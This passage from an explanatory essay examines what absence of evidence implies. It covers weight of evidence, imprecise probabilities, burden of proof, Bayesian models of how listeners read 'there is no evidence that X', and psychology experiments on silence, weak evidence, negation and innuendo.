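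- For the untested coin, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 11/12, or about 92%.
- For the tested coin, it rises from 1/2 to 5,011/10,012, or about 50.05%.

The second coin has more of what Keynes called the "weight" of evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight in either case, because the conclusion then rests on more relevant information. In his example, one urn is known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls, while another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but it has more weight for the first. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

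The 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails are strong evidence that the coin is roughly fair, even though they look like balanced evidence. Balanced evidence about a treatment works differently. If one study has a likelihood ratio of 3 for a benefit and an independent study has a ratio of 1/3, their combined ratio is 1, and a prior of 20% stays at 20%, as it would with no evidence. But researchers have a reason to run a study if none exists, and to find out why the results differ if studies conflict.

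### A range instead of a number

The philosopher James Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that people should not adopt a precise probability when evidence is missing or ambiguous. He represents a person's opinion by a set of probability assignments, which can be pictured as a committee whose members each have a precise probability for X. The person is definitely more confident in X than in its denial only if every member is. The members' probabilities are all very close to one half for the tested coin, but may spread over most of the range from 0 to 1 for the untested coin.

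This avoids having to choose between the rows of the cube table, because the committee can include a member for each row. It also separates "the chances are even" from "I have no idea", which a single number cannot do.

The main objection is that imprecise probabilities give poor guidance for decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines two bets offered one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. The first loses $10 if X is true and wins $15 if X is false. The second has the payoffs reversed. Taking both gains $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability for X will want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking if the probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. If the person's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, however, some of them count against the first bet and others against the second,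 so the person seems free to refuse both and miss out on a certain $5. A defender could add a rule against refusing both, but Elga objects that this makes the second decision depend on a bet that is already over.

Learning is also difficult when the range is very wide. Suppose an observation has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of X. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes a range from about 0.92 to 0.999, which clearly favours X. But if the committee includes every probability between 0 and 1, some members start so close to 0 that they are still close to 0 afterwards, and the range does not narrow at all. A person who expressed complete ignorance with this full range could therefore never learn anything. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* goes further and defends precise, equal probabilities against such ranges.

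A narrower range allows learning, but something has to justify its limits. For the teapot, what people know about rockets justifies a range very close to 0. So a range, like a single number, has to come from background knowledge, though a range can show how little of that knowledge there is.

### Leaving the question open

Someone with no evidence about X may prefer to say they are suspending judgement rather than give a probability. Friedman (2011), in *Suspended Judgment*, treats suspension as an attitude of its own, alongside belief and disbelief, and not simply as having a probability near one half. It is more than a lack of belief, since a person who has never wondered about the number of stars has no belief about it but has not suspended judgement either. In a later essay, Friedman describes it as "a questioning attitude". Beliefs are about propositions, such as that the number of stars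 is even, while suspension is about the question of whether it is.

On this account, a person can suspend judgement at many levels of confidence. A doctor who thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of working, and is waiting for a trial before making up her mind, has suspended judgement. If she reports "fifty-fifty" to show that she is undecided, she misstates her estimate.

Friedman also makes a much stronger claim, that suspension can be permissible even when the probability should be 0. Consider a spinner that can stop at any of infinitely many points. In the standard mathematics each exact point has a probability of 0, yet it seems permissible to suspend judgement about whether the spinner will stop at a chosen point. If so, suspension cannot be the same as having a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Del Rio (2023), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that Friedman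 confuses two notions of rationality, one of which concerns what a person's evidence permits. Whoever is right, the doctor's case is enough to show that suspension differs from even odds.

### Who has to prove it

When neither side has evidence, people often say that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. They may mean this as a rule about who must speak first or as a judgement about what is probably true, and the two have different consequences.

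In *The Presumption of Atheism*, Flew (1972) proposes that debate about God's existence should start from atheism. Flew uses "atheist" for anyone who is not a theist, including people who have no view. The theist should first explain what "God" means and then give sufficient reasons to think that God exists. Flew compares this rule with the presumption of innocence and calls both "procedural and not substantive".

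Presuming that defendants are innocent differs from judging that they are probably innocent. Flew notes that prosecutors succeed more often than not, which counts against that judgement but is no reason to give up the presumption. Which presumption to adopt also depends on people's aims, whereas a probability should not. Flew says that a presumption of guilt would be the rational policy for someone who cares more about convicting every guilty person than about sparing the innocent. In a footnote, he observes that asking people to prove they are entitled to welfare payments does not assume that most applicants are cheats.

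As a rule of debate, then, the presumption of atheism implies nothing about how probable God's existence is. In *A Reply to Flew's "The Presumption of Atheism"*, Evans notes that a prosecutor who must prove guilt can still believe the defendant is guilty. But Flew also says that until someone produces grounds for theism, the only reasonable position is his kind of atheism or agnosticism. A rule about who speaks first cannot justify this advice about what to believe. Flew bases it on a separate principle, that knowledge requires grounds. *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?* objects that people in different circumstances can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence, so the starting point is less neutral than Flew supposes.

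The philosopher Michael Scriven went further in *Primary Philosophy* (1966), holding that if there is no evidence at all that something exists, people should disbelieve in it, as adults disbelieve in Santa Claus. Copan, in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*, replies that even if theists had no good arguments, this would not show that atheism is true. The agnostic whom Oppy describes in *Weak Agnosticism Defended* likewise refuses to conclude that something does not exist just because there is no evidence that it does.

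Scriven's rule is about belief, so it has to give acceptable results for particular claims. It cannot apply to every claim because, as the Stanford entry notes, having no grounds to expect heads is no reason to expect tails. Restricting the rule to claims that something exists is not enough either. Intelligent life in distant galaxies, the entry's example, could exist without anyone here having evidence of it. "The number of stars is odd" is also a claim that something exists, since it amounts to saying that if someone paired off the stars, there would be one left over. There is no evidence for this claim, so under the rule, people should believe that the number is even.

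The rule works when the thing would probably have left evidence, as in a failed search, or when its prior probability was already low. Santa Claus meets both conditions, since parents know who bought the presents and reindeer do not fly. The example therefore gives little support to a rule about missing evidence alone. *Default Agnosticism* (2021) defends agnosticism as the default position against such comparisons with Santa Claus and orbiting teapots.

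Another way to defend a default is to state its probability openly. According to *A Default Argument for Atheism* (2009), the philosopher Michael Tooley gives God a prior of one third because he takes that to be the prior probability that an all-powerful, all-knowing being is also good. He gets this number by treating good, evil and indifferent as equally probable. The cube factory objection applies here too, since "good" and "not good" would give one half, and a finer scale of moral character would give less than a third.

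Russell used the teapot to make two different points. In 1952 he used it to argue that believers should not expect sceptics to disprove their doctrines, which is a point about the burden of proof. In 1958 he said that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice, and that he considered the Christian God just as unlikely. A reader could accept the first point and still reject the second.

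### When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

Survey researchers have found that many people express ignorance as a number. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys that asked people to estimate the chances of relatively unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The answers contained an unexpected cluster at 50%. In their two studies, the cluster appeared when people could write any percentage and vanished when they answered on a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that some respondents had used "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they had no idea.

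Such answers can distort a survey badly. Suppose that 80 people estimate a risk at 5% and 20 others write "50" because they do not know. The average is 14%, nearly three times what the people who had an estimate gave. A researcher who took the numbers literally would report that the public greatly exaggerates the risk.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what affects the size of the cluster of answers at 50, and describe people who write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty" without intending the number. Wording also affects how people interpret probabilities they are given. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, presented 1,202 participants with probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. The cluster at 50 was a bigger problem with words alone than with numbers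 or both, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

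## Why does "no evidence that X" often sound like "X is false"?

Someone who hears "there is no evidence that this supplement damages the liver" usually does not know whether anyone has checked, so they have to guess, and the best clue is often who is speaking. If a liver specialist says it, that suggests researchers have studied the supplement and would probably have noticed any damage. A shop assistant who says the same thing may mean only that no customer has complained. The specialist's statement is a better reason to think the supplement is safe, even though the literal claim is the same.

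### What else the speaker could have said

Listeners often learn more from a remark than its words literally mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained this by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate. They give as much information as is needed, keep to what is relevant, and avoid saying things for which they lack adequate evidence. In one of Grice's examples (see *Paul Grice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a driver says they are low on petrol and someone replies that there is a filling station around the corner. The driver can infer that the station is probably open, because mentioning a closed one would not help. This is an implicature, something the listener infers from the speaker's choice to say one thing and not another.

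A listener who hears "there is no evidence that X" can draw inferences from what the speaker chose not to say. If the speaker knew that nobody had looked, saying so would have been shorter and more informative, so somebody probably has looked. But a speaker who knew that X was false could have said that too, so the phrase also suggests that the speaker is not sure. That should make the listener slower to conclude that X is false.

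Listeners may discount this last point because Grice's rules can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without sufficient evidence. Suppose a scientist has run a good study and found no sign of X. "X is false" would be more informative but goes slightly beyond the results, so the scientist says "there is no evidence". A listener who knows how cautiously scientists talk may take this to mean "X is false" and be roughly right. The same inference is unreliable when a scientist uses the phrase about a question nobody has studied.

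A speaker who says "there is no evidence" implies, but does not state, that someone has looked for it. The speaker could add "but nobody has looked" without contradiction, though this would surprise many listeners.

### A model of the listener

A simple model shows how much the implied search matters. Let q be the listener's estimate, before learning whether any evidence exists, of the probability that somebody searched for evidence of X, and let d be the detection rate of such a search. Assume that a search never produces evidence for a false claim, that people are equally likely to search whether or not X is true, and that the speaker knows what any search found and reports it honestly.

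1. If X is false, there is certain to be no evidence for it.
2. If X is true, there is evidence only if somebody searched and the search succeeded, which has a probability of q × d. The probability of no evidence is therefore 1 − qd.
3. The likelihood ratio for hearing "there is no evidence" is the second probability divided by the first, or 1 − qd.

With a prior of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.8, the results are as follows.

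| What the listener thinks about the search | q | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody certainly searched | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Somebody very probably searched | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| A search is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Probably nobody searched | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Nobody searched | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Two people who hear the same sentence and agree about how good a search would be can therefore end up at 22% and 48% because they disagree about whether a search took place. If the speaker says "nobody has looked", both should set q to 0, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and leaves them both at 50%.

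The 2002 review of light therapy could easily have misled a reader in this way. A reader who took q to be 0.9 would have lowered their probability from 50% to 22% on the basis of trials that did not exist.

The choice of words can itself change the listener's estimate of q. Suppose half of 200 claims are true, and researchers have investigated half of the true ones and half of the false ones. With a detection rate of 0.8, they find evidence for 40 of the 50 true claims they investigate. That leaves 60 true claims and 100 false ones without evidence. If speakers say "there is no evidence" about all 160, a claim they describe this way has a 37.5% chance of being true.

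Now suppose that speakers are more careful, and say "nobody has looked" about 80 of the 100 claims that nobody has investigated. They then say "there is no evidence" about only 20 true claims and 60 false ones, so the chance that such a claim is true falls to 25%. A careless "no evidence" becomes more misleading as other people speak more carefully, because a listener who wrongly assumes the speaker is being careful will put the chance at 25% when it should be 37.5%.

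### When the assumptions fail

People often decide whether to search based on what they already suspect. Suppose doctors investigate a drug's side effects mainly after patients complain, so they have a 60% chance of investigating a harmful drug and a 20% chance of investigating a harmless one. Then "nobody has looked" is mildly reassuring, because it has a 40% probability if the drug is harmful and an 80% probability if it is harmless. This lowers a 50% probability of harm to 33%. If only the manufacturer could run the study, and it avoids testing products it suspects are harmful, the two figures may be reversed, and "nobody has looked" would then raise the probability of harm from 50% to 67%. The phrase leaves the probability of X unchanged only if the decision to search was unrelated to whether X is true.

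False alarms weaken the inference. If a search has a probability f of producing apparent evidence for a false claim, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − qd)/(1 − qf). With q at 0.9, d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the posterior rises only from 22% to 24%. But if a search produced apparent evidence just as often for false claims as for true ones, the listener would learn nothing from its failure to find any.

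The speaker may also not know what others have found. Suppose the speaker would know of existing evidence only half the time, and says "there is no evidence" whenever none comes to mind. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − 0.5qd, and with q at 0.9 the posterior is 39%. The specialist's statement should therefore count for more than the shop assistant's, even if both are equally honest.

### Faint praise

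Psychologists have tested whether people draw related inferences from lukewarm references, unanswered questions, weak arguments and remarks that something is absent. None of the studies of these inferences described below gave participants the sentence "there is no evidence that X". They can therefore show that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, but not how strongly that sentence affects them.

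In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again. Some read a reference from his mathematics teacher, which mentioned only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. Others read the same words from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The rest read detailed praise of his mathematical ability from the teacher, followed by the remark about punctuality.

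Punctuality is a small point in James's favour, but the teacher's remark about it lowered his ratings when it stood alone and raised them when it followed the detailed praise. The same remark from the tutor had no reliable effect.

Harris and colleagues explain this with a model in which a referee can say that James is good at mathematics, say that he is not, or leave the subject out. Leaving it out counts against him if the referee is more likely to do so when he is bad at mathematics than when he is good at it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a teacher would leave mathematics out for 10% of students who are good at it and 60% of those who are not. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of one sixth, so if the probability that James is good at mathematics was 50%, it falls to 14%. A tutor who knows nothing about his mathematics would leave it out either way, so the ratio is close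 to 1.

To test the model, the researchers asked the students how likely each kind of referee was to mention or omit James's ability. The ratings predicted from these answers correlated with the students' actual ratings at 0.43. This leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained, though the researchers call it a good fit. The evidence that expertise matters is also modest. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts a difference in just the predicted direction.

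This inference resembles the one from "no evidence", with the teacher acting like someone who has looked for evidence. Harris and colleagues compare it to reading a railway timetable. If Oxford is not on the list of stops, passengers conclude that the train does not stop there, because they assume the list is complete. But the students in the experiment had to notice the omission themselves, whereas a listener who is told "there is no evidence" only has to work out why there is none.

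### Silence and evasion

A speaker's motives matter as well as their knowledge. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) model a person who wants others to believe a claim but is reluctant to lie. The person will state the claim if it is true but may say nothing if it is false, so silence is evidence that it is false. The inference is stronger if the person is well informed and has a lot to lose by lying.

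In their first study, 325 British participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and was asked either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street. Participants took silence as a sign that the reforms had not made the nation wealthier when the question was about wealth, but that the reforms had worsened the nation's debt when it was about debt. Both effects were stronger for the finance minister and in parliament.

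Young and colleagues also asked 49 other people how biased, knowledgeable and constrained they expected such politicians to be, and fed their answers into the model. Its predictions accounted for 98% of the variation between the average judgements in the eight situations, though averages don't show the great deal of disagreement between individuals.

The model predicted the results of the second study less well. Its 185 participants read about Keith, who said nothing when someone asked whether his colleague Carl had committed an offence such as embezzling money. When Keith was Carl's friend, people drew roughly the conclusions that the model predicted. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would suggest Carl's innocence most strongly if he worked with Carl every day and was speaking at an official enquiry. Instead, it suggested innocence more strongly if he rarely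 saw Carl or was at a party. The researchers suspect that participants thought Keith might keep quiet to avoid trouble with his colleagues, but they tried adding this motive to the model and no version reproduced the results. A listener who considers only one of the many possible reasons for silence may draw the wrong conclusion.

Debates are another example. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* points out that someone who stops arguing may seem to have run out of arguments. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep talking, even when they have nothing to add.

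Young and colleagues expect evasive answers such as "no comment" often to have the same effect as silence, though they did not test this. "There is no evidence" can also be evasive. Suppose a minister is accused of taking a bribe, and observers think the accusation has a 20% chance of being true. An innocent minister will usually reply "I took no bribe", and perhaps one time in ten will say "there is no evidence that I took a bribe". A guilty minister afraid of being caught in a lie might give the second reply four times in ten. With these invented figures, the second reply has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of guilt and raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 50%. "No evidence that X" can therefore sound like "X is true" if the speaker had an obvious reason to deny X outright but did not.

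### Weak evidence that lowers belief

Weak evidence for a claim should raise its probability slightly. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) illustrates this with two bags of sweets, one containing 55 caramels and 45 green sweets, the other 45 caramels and 55 red sweets. If someone picks a bag at random and draws a caramel, the probability that it came from the first bag rises from 50% to 55%. But the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that weak evidence can make people less confident than no evidence would, which they called the weak evidence effect.

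*The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment in which 98 Americans judged how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in 2010. Some first read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race in the state. According to NHPR, those who read this gave an average rating of 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 among those who did not, even though a separate group agreed that the endorsement favoured a Republican win.

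The participants also chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won. Those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to bet. The bet had the higher average payoff at any probability above one third, and the average ratings in both groups were well above that, so caution about risk must have influenced the choices too. Brown University (2011) reports the same effect in a more ordinary case, where people were less willing to bet that milk would spoil by a certain date after learning that the fridge had lost power for 30 minutes.

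Fernbach and his colleagues think that people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. They asked participants whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years, a question reproduced in Fang and Li's *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (2025). Some participants first read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops. The researchers think these participants asked themselves whether 9,000 troops would be enough, while the others thought of their own, probably better, reasons to expect stability. An earlier paper by the same three psychologists, *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, supports this idea. Medical professionals and students overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect to its cause.

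The participants may instead have inferred from the speaker's choice of evidence that there was probably nothing better. Several commenters made this point under *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the research. But according to the paper's abstract, which the post reproduces, the second experiment ruled this explanation out.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested the explanation in a game where everyone knew the speaker's motive. Five hidden sticks were each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wanted a judge to decide that the sticks averaged more than 5 inches, and the other wanted the judge to decide that they averaged less. Each contestant could show the judge one stick.

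Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, it slightly favours "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, it favours the opposite conclusion, because none of the others is more than 6 inches. The expected average of all five is then only about 3.8 inches, assuming that the sticks come in whole inches and that every length is equally common.

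The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they would expect each contestant to show, and then acted as the judge. Two thirds expected contestants to begin with their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their average confidence in the contestant's conclusion was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the others it was 50.1, so the stick neither reduced nor increased their confidence.

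This is good evidence that expectations about the speaker are linked to the effect, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to expect strong or weak evidence. They acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Asking about the contestants' strategy first may also have encouraged participants to think about it. The researchers' model fitted the data better than rival models without social reasoning, but its lead over the best of these was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

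Both explanations can be right. In the stick game, the participants knew that the speaker wanted to persuade them. Participants in the election experiment read a fact from researchers with no obvious stake in the result, so they had less reason to assume it was the strongest evidence available. Barnett and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may produce the effect.

None of this shows that telling people "there is no evidence" makes them more confident. In the election experiment, the group with "no evidence" did not read about the endorsement. Nobody told them that evidence for a Republican win was missing, and they could use whatever they already knew. If Barnett and colleagues are right, an explicit admission from an advocate should make people less confident. A campaigner who concedes that there is no evidence for a treatment is like a contestant with no long stick to show.

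### What the word "no" adds

People do not usually mention that something is absent unless somebody might have expected it. Rees and Rohde (2022), in *Effects of negation and knowledgeability on pragmatic inferences*, tested what people infer from such statements. They showed 408 people text messages from a traveller in an invented place called Lausbern. Some messages said "There's snow" and others "There's no snow", and the participants then said whether it usually snows there. A similar pair of messages described an invented food that came with or without cream.

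The researchers counted an answer as an inference if it went against the message, such as "yes, it usually snows" after "There's no snow". The odds of such an answer were about 11 times as high after a negative message as after a positive one. Whether Lausbern was the traveller's destination or only a stopover made no detectable difference. Rees and Rohde had expected people to infer more from a traveller who knew the place, and suspect that the two situations were too similar to show the effect.

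The large effect of negation fits the idea that negation signals a surprise, but does not establish it. Participants counted as making the inference if they answered "yes" after a negative message and "no" after a positive one. A participant who answered "yes" to everything, or who assumed that any weather worth mentioning must be common there, would therefore have produced the same pattern.

"There's no snow" resembles "there is no evidence" in form, but listeners could interpret the surprise in two ways. If they infer that someone expected evidence, they may raise their estimate of the detection rate, which makes the absence of evidence count more heavily against X. If they infer that someone had a reason to suspect X, they may think X more probable. The Lausbern experiment cannot show which inference is stronger, and mentioning X may itself have effects.

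### When the inference misleads

A listener who hears "no evidence that X" can reasonably infer that X is probably false if somebody has searched seriously for evidence and the speaker would know of any and mention it. A listener who reasons well can still go wrong by misjudging what the speaker knows or would mention.

Grice's account depends on speakers choosing their words to fit what they know. But people writing medical papers often use "there is no evidence to suggest" out of habit. A reader may then infer that someone searched for evidence, even though the writer didn't choose the phrase to convey that.

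The speaker may also be using "evidence" in the restricted sense. Suppose a doctor knows of promising case reports but no randomised trials, and says "there is no evidence". The patient may assume that the doctor would have mentioned any promising reports, and conclude that there are none.

Repetition causes a different error, because a reader may treat two newspaper reports quoting the same official as the results of two separate searches. With a likelihood ratio of 0.28 for each report, the reader's probability for X would fall from 50% to 22% and then to 7%. The second report should have almost no effect, because it comes from the same source as the first.

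People can allow for other explanations if they learn about them. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, described a car rental market to participants and then showed them a message from the second-largest company, based on the slogan "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". In one version, richer companies could advertise more, so advertising rather than better service could explain the leader's popularity. In another, both companies advertised about equally. The share of participants who said the message made them more likely to choose the smaller company was 10 percentage points higher in the first version than in the second (the analysis covered 1,711 participants across all versions). People took popularity less seriously as a sign of quality when they had another explanation for it. Likewise, a reader who learns that nobody has funded a study has another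 explanation for the missing evidence, and less reason to conclude that X is false.

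## Does naming only one hypothesis favour it?

A drug can help patients, harm them or make no difference. If nobody has tested it, there is no evidence for any of the three, but a writer who reports "no evidence that the drug helps" mentions only the first. Reporting "no evidence that the drug harms" would be equally accurate and would probably give readers a different impression.

Naming only the benefit might make readers doubt it, because the wording implies that someone looked for a benefit and found no evidence of one. Salisbury argues the opposite, that the words "a beneficial effect" lead readers to expect one. Salisbury similarly objects that saying "long-term trials are needed to establish the safety" of a lotion assumes that the trials will find it safe.

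The lotion example is more convincing. People can establish only what is true, so a trial meant to "establish the safety" of a lotion can succeed only by finding the lotion safe. But someone can write "a beneficial effect" without assuming that the effect exists, just as they can write "no evidence of a burglar" without assuming there was a burglar. The published sentence about light therapy fits Salisbury's description better because the reviewers wrote "the benefits", and someone who speaks of "the burglar" normally assumes there was one.

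### "That" and "whether"

An obvious remedy is to replace "that" with "whether". Salisbury rewrites "limited evidence for the effectiveness of bypass surgery" as a call for research into "whether or not" the surgery is effective. The change affects meaning as well as tone, because the two wordings are true in different circumstances. In the table, any evidence that exists all points the same way.

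| What researchers have | "No evidence that it helps" | "No evidence that it does not help" | "Not known whether it helps" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence at all | True | True | True |
| Some evidence of a benefit | False | True | True |
| Some evidence against a benefit | True | False | True |
| Conclusive evidence of a benefit | False | True | False |
| Conclusive evidence against a benefit | True | False | False |

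A statement that there is no evidence for one hypothesis can be true when there is conclusive evidence for the other. If nobody has looked, there is no evidence for either. The maker of an untested drug can therefore truthfully say there is no evidence that it is dangerous, while a competitor truthfully says there is no evidence that it is safe.

"Not known whether" treats the two sides alike. Knowing whether a drug helps means knowing that it does or knowing that it does not, so swapping the two does not change the meaning. But the sentence is less informative. It is true in the first three rows of the table, which warrant quite different probabilities, because knowledge requires more than some evidence. A speaker who has seen three promising trials and says only that it is "not known whether the drug works" has left out evidence the listener would want to know about.

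"Whether the drug helps" still names only one of the three possibilities, and the reader must infer that "or not" covers both harm and no effect. Salisbury rewords another sentence about bypass surgery to ask whether it is "more or less effective" than the alternative. This mentions both directions, but not the possibility that the two treatments are equally effective.

### What a denial presupposes

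The Lausbern experiment rests on an old idea, that people seldom deny something nobody has suggested. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2007), in *Modus Tollens, Modus Shmollens*, trace it through several earlier writers. The psychologist Peter Wason held that people generally use negative statements to emphasise that a fact is contrary to expectation. In an example from the linguist Talmy Givón, someone who hears out of the blue that Sally is not pregnant is likely to ask whether she was supposed to be, a question that "Sally is pregnant" would not prompt.

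Listeners infer this expectation from the speaker's decision to mention the matter at all, so it is an implicature. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, citing the linguist Laurence Horn, say it is not part of the meaning of "not". "Sally is not pregnant" can be true even if nobody ever thought she was.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested how far people take this inference by giving French students short problems. In one, Carole and Didier are eating soup. The students read that a soup that tastes like garlic generally contains garlic, and that Carole tells Didier there is no garlic in this soup. Logically, this suggests that the soup does not taste like garlic. But in problems of this kind, 55% of the 58 students in the analysis drew the opposite conclusion, presumably because Carole would otherwise have had no reason to mention garlic. When the problem simply stated that there was no garlic, without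 anyone saying so to someone else, only 28% did.

The effect was weaker in a second experiment with 45 students, where 31% drew the illogical conclusion after Carole's remark and 15% after the plain statement. The students also said whether, according to Carole, Didier had thought there was garlic in the soup. After the remark 70% said yes, compared with 36% after the plain statement. They all answered the plain version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

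These students inferred that Didier had a reason to suspect garlic. They did not say that the soup contained any, and Carole's denial may well have convinced them that it contained none. Someone who hears "there is no evidence that the drug helps" may likewise infer that somebody had a reason to expect a benefit.

Either that inference or the missing evidence can have the larger effect. In an invented example, a listener thinks an unfamiliar herb has a 10% chance of improving memory, then hears that there is no evidence that it does.

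1. The listener learns that people take the idea seriously. If they are three times as likely to do so when a herb works, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability rises to 25%.
2. The listener then considers the missing evidence. If a search was as likely as not to have taken place and had a detection rate of 0.8, the ratio is 0.6, and the probability falls to 17%.

The listener ends up more confident than before, as Salisbury would predict, even though the missing evidence counted against the herb. If it were certain that a search had taken place, the second ratio would be 0.2 and the probability would end at about 6%, consistent with the opposite prediction. A listener who already knew that people were discussing the herb would learn nothing from hearing it mentioned, and could only become more doubtful.

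Positive statements can also suggest a dispute. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025), a lecture on the language of uncertainty, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen reports that people trusted the statement "Jack has two cars" more than the same statement with an assurance that it was certain. He suggests that mentioning certainty implies that somebody has doubted the claim.

### One name out of a million

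Mentioning a hypothesis is evidence for it only if the person who mentions it had some reason to choose it. Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a city of a million people, with no clues. A detective says that Mortimer Q. Snodgrass could have done it and proposes that the police consider him. Yudkowsky calls singling out a suspect without evidence "privileging the hypothesis". If the detective picked the name at random, the probability that Snodgrass is guilty is still one in a million, but the police are now thinking about him instead of the other 999,999 people.

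Singling out a suspect does more damage when a clue arrives. Suppose two more detectives name people they dislike. One of these people has black hair, the other has blonde hair, and Snodgrass has brown hair. A witness then says the killer had brown hair. Only Snodgrass fits among the three, so the police may think they have solved the case. But if a quarter of the city has brown hair, the clue has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that Snodgrass is guilty from one in a million to about four in a million.

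Before the witness came forward, "there is no evidence that Snodgrass did it" and "it is not known whether Snodgrass did it" would both have been true. Using "whether" instead of "that" would not have helped him, because both sentences single him out.

However, people usually have a reason for mentioning a particular hypothesis. A company usually tests a drug because laboratory results or earlier patients suggested it might work, so a reader may be right to treat the existence of a trial as slight evidence in the drug's favour. The police would also be right to take Snodgrass more seriously if the detective had heard something from an informant. The mistake is to consider a hypothesis more likely because someone mentioned it, when nobody has a reason to favour it.

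### Innuendo in headlines

In *Incrimination through innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested whether a headline can harm a person's reputation even when it is phrased as a question or a denial. Participants read headlines and gave their impressions of the people named in them. Some headlines made an accusation, such as "Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia". Others posed an accusation as a question or denied it, and some were neutral. The questions did nearly as much damage as the accusations. The denials did less, but still left a worse impression than the neutral headlines. In a second experiment, attributing the headlines to a less credible newspaper weakened the effect of outright accusations more than that of innuendo.

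The result for questions suggests that "whether" may not make a sentence neutral. "Is Bob Talbert linked with the Mafia?" does not take sides either, yet readers thought worse of him. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) offer an explanation in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. They argue that people who hear a leading question infer from conversational rules that the questioner had evidence for it, and so treat the question itself as a kind of evidence.

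Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found a similar effect using a news story about a fictional politician who suddenly resigned. People who read innuendo connecting the resignation with a scandal investigation viewed the politician less favourably than a control group did.

These experiments measured readers' opinions of a person, not how likely they thought it was that the person had done something wrong. A reader might think it unlikely that Talbert has Mafia connections and still prefer to avoid him, since trusting a criminal could be harmful. The effect may therefore not apply to claims about a drug's benefits. For accusations, though, "no evidence" could do more harm than the denials in the headlines. "No evidence of links with the Mafia" would probably protect Talbert less than "not linked with the Mafia", because it leaves open that the accusation is true.

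### The same probability in different words

Probability phrases allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether two wordings convey the same probability before comparing their other effects. Teigen calls phrases such as "possible" positive because they draw attention to an event happening, and phrases such as "uncertain" negative because they draw attention to it not happening.

In an early demonstration, Teigen described two forecasters. One said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was not quite certain that it would. Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster meant the higher probability. When Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, two thirds chose the first forecaster. People judged the positive phrase more accurate even though it conveyed a lower probability.

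Teigen and a colleague, Wibecke Brun, later developed a test for the direction of a phrase in which people finish a sentence. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…", people give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain…", they give reasons against one, such as a larger supply.

The direction of a phrase can also affect advice. Teigen and Brun told participants about a patient who was considering a new treatment for migraine. Some read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, others that this was "quite uncertain", and others that the chance was 30–35%, which the researchers took to be about what both phrases meant. Juanchich (2024) reports that 91% recommended the treatment after the positive phrase, 58% after the number and 32% after the negative phrase. If some people took "quite uncertain" to mean less than 30%, part of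 this gap reflects a difference in the probability they understood rather than in the phrase's direction. Whether a one-in-three chance is worth taking depends on the treatment's cost and side effects, so the 58% can't be treated as the correct rate of recommendation either.

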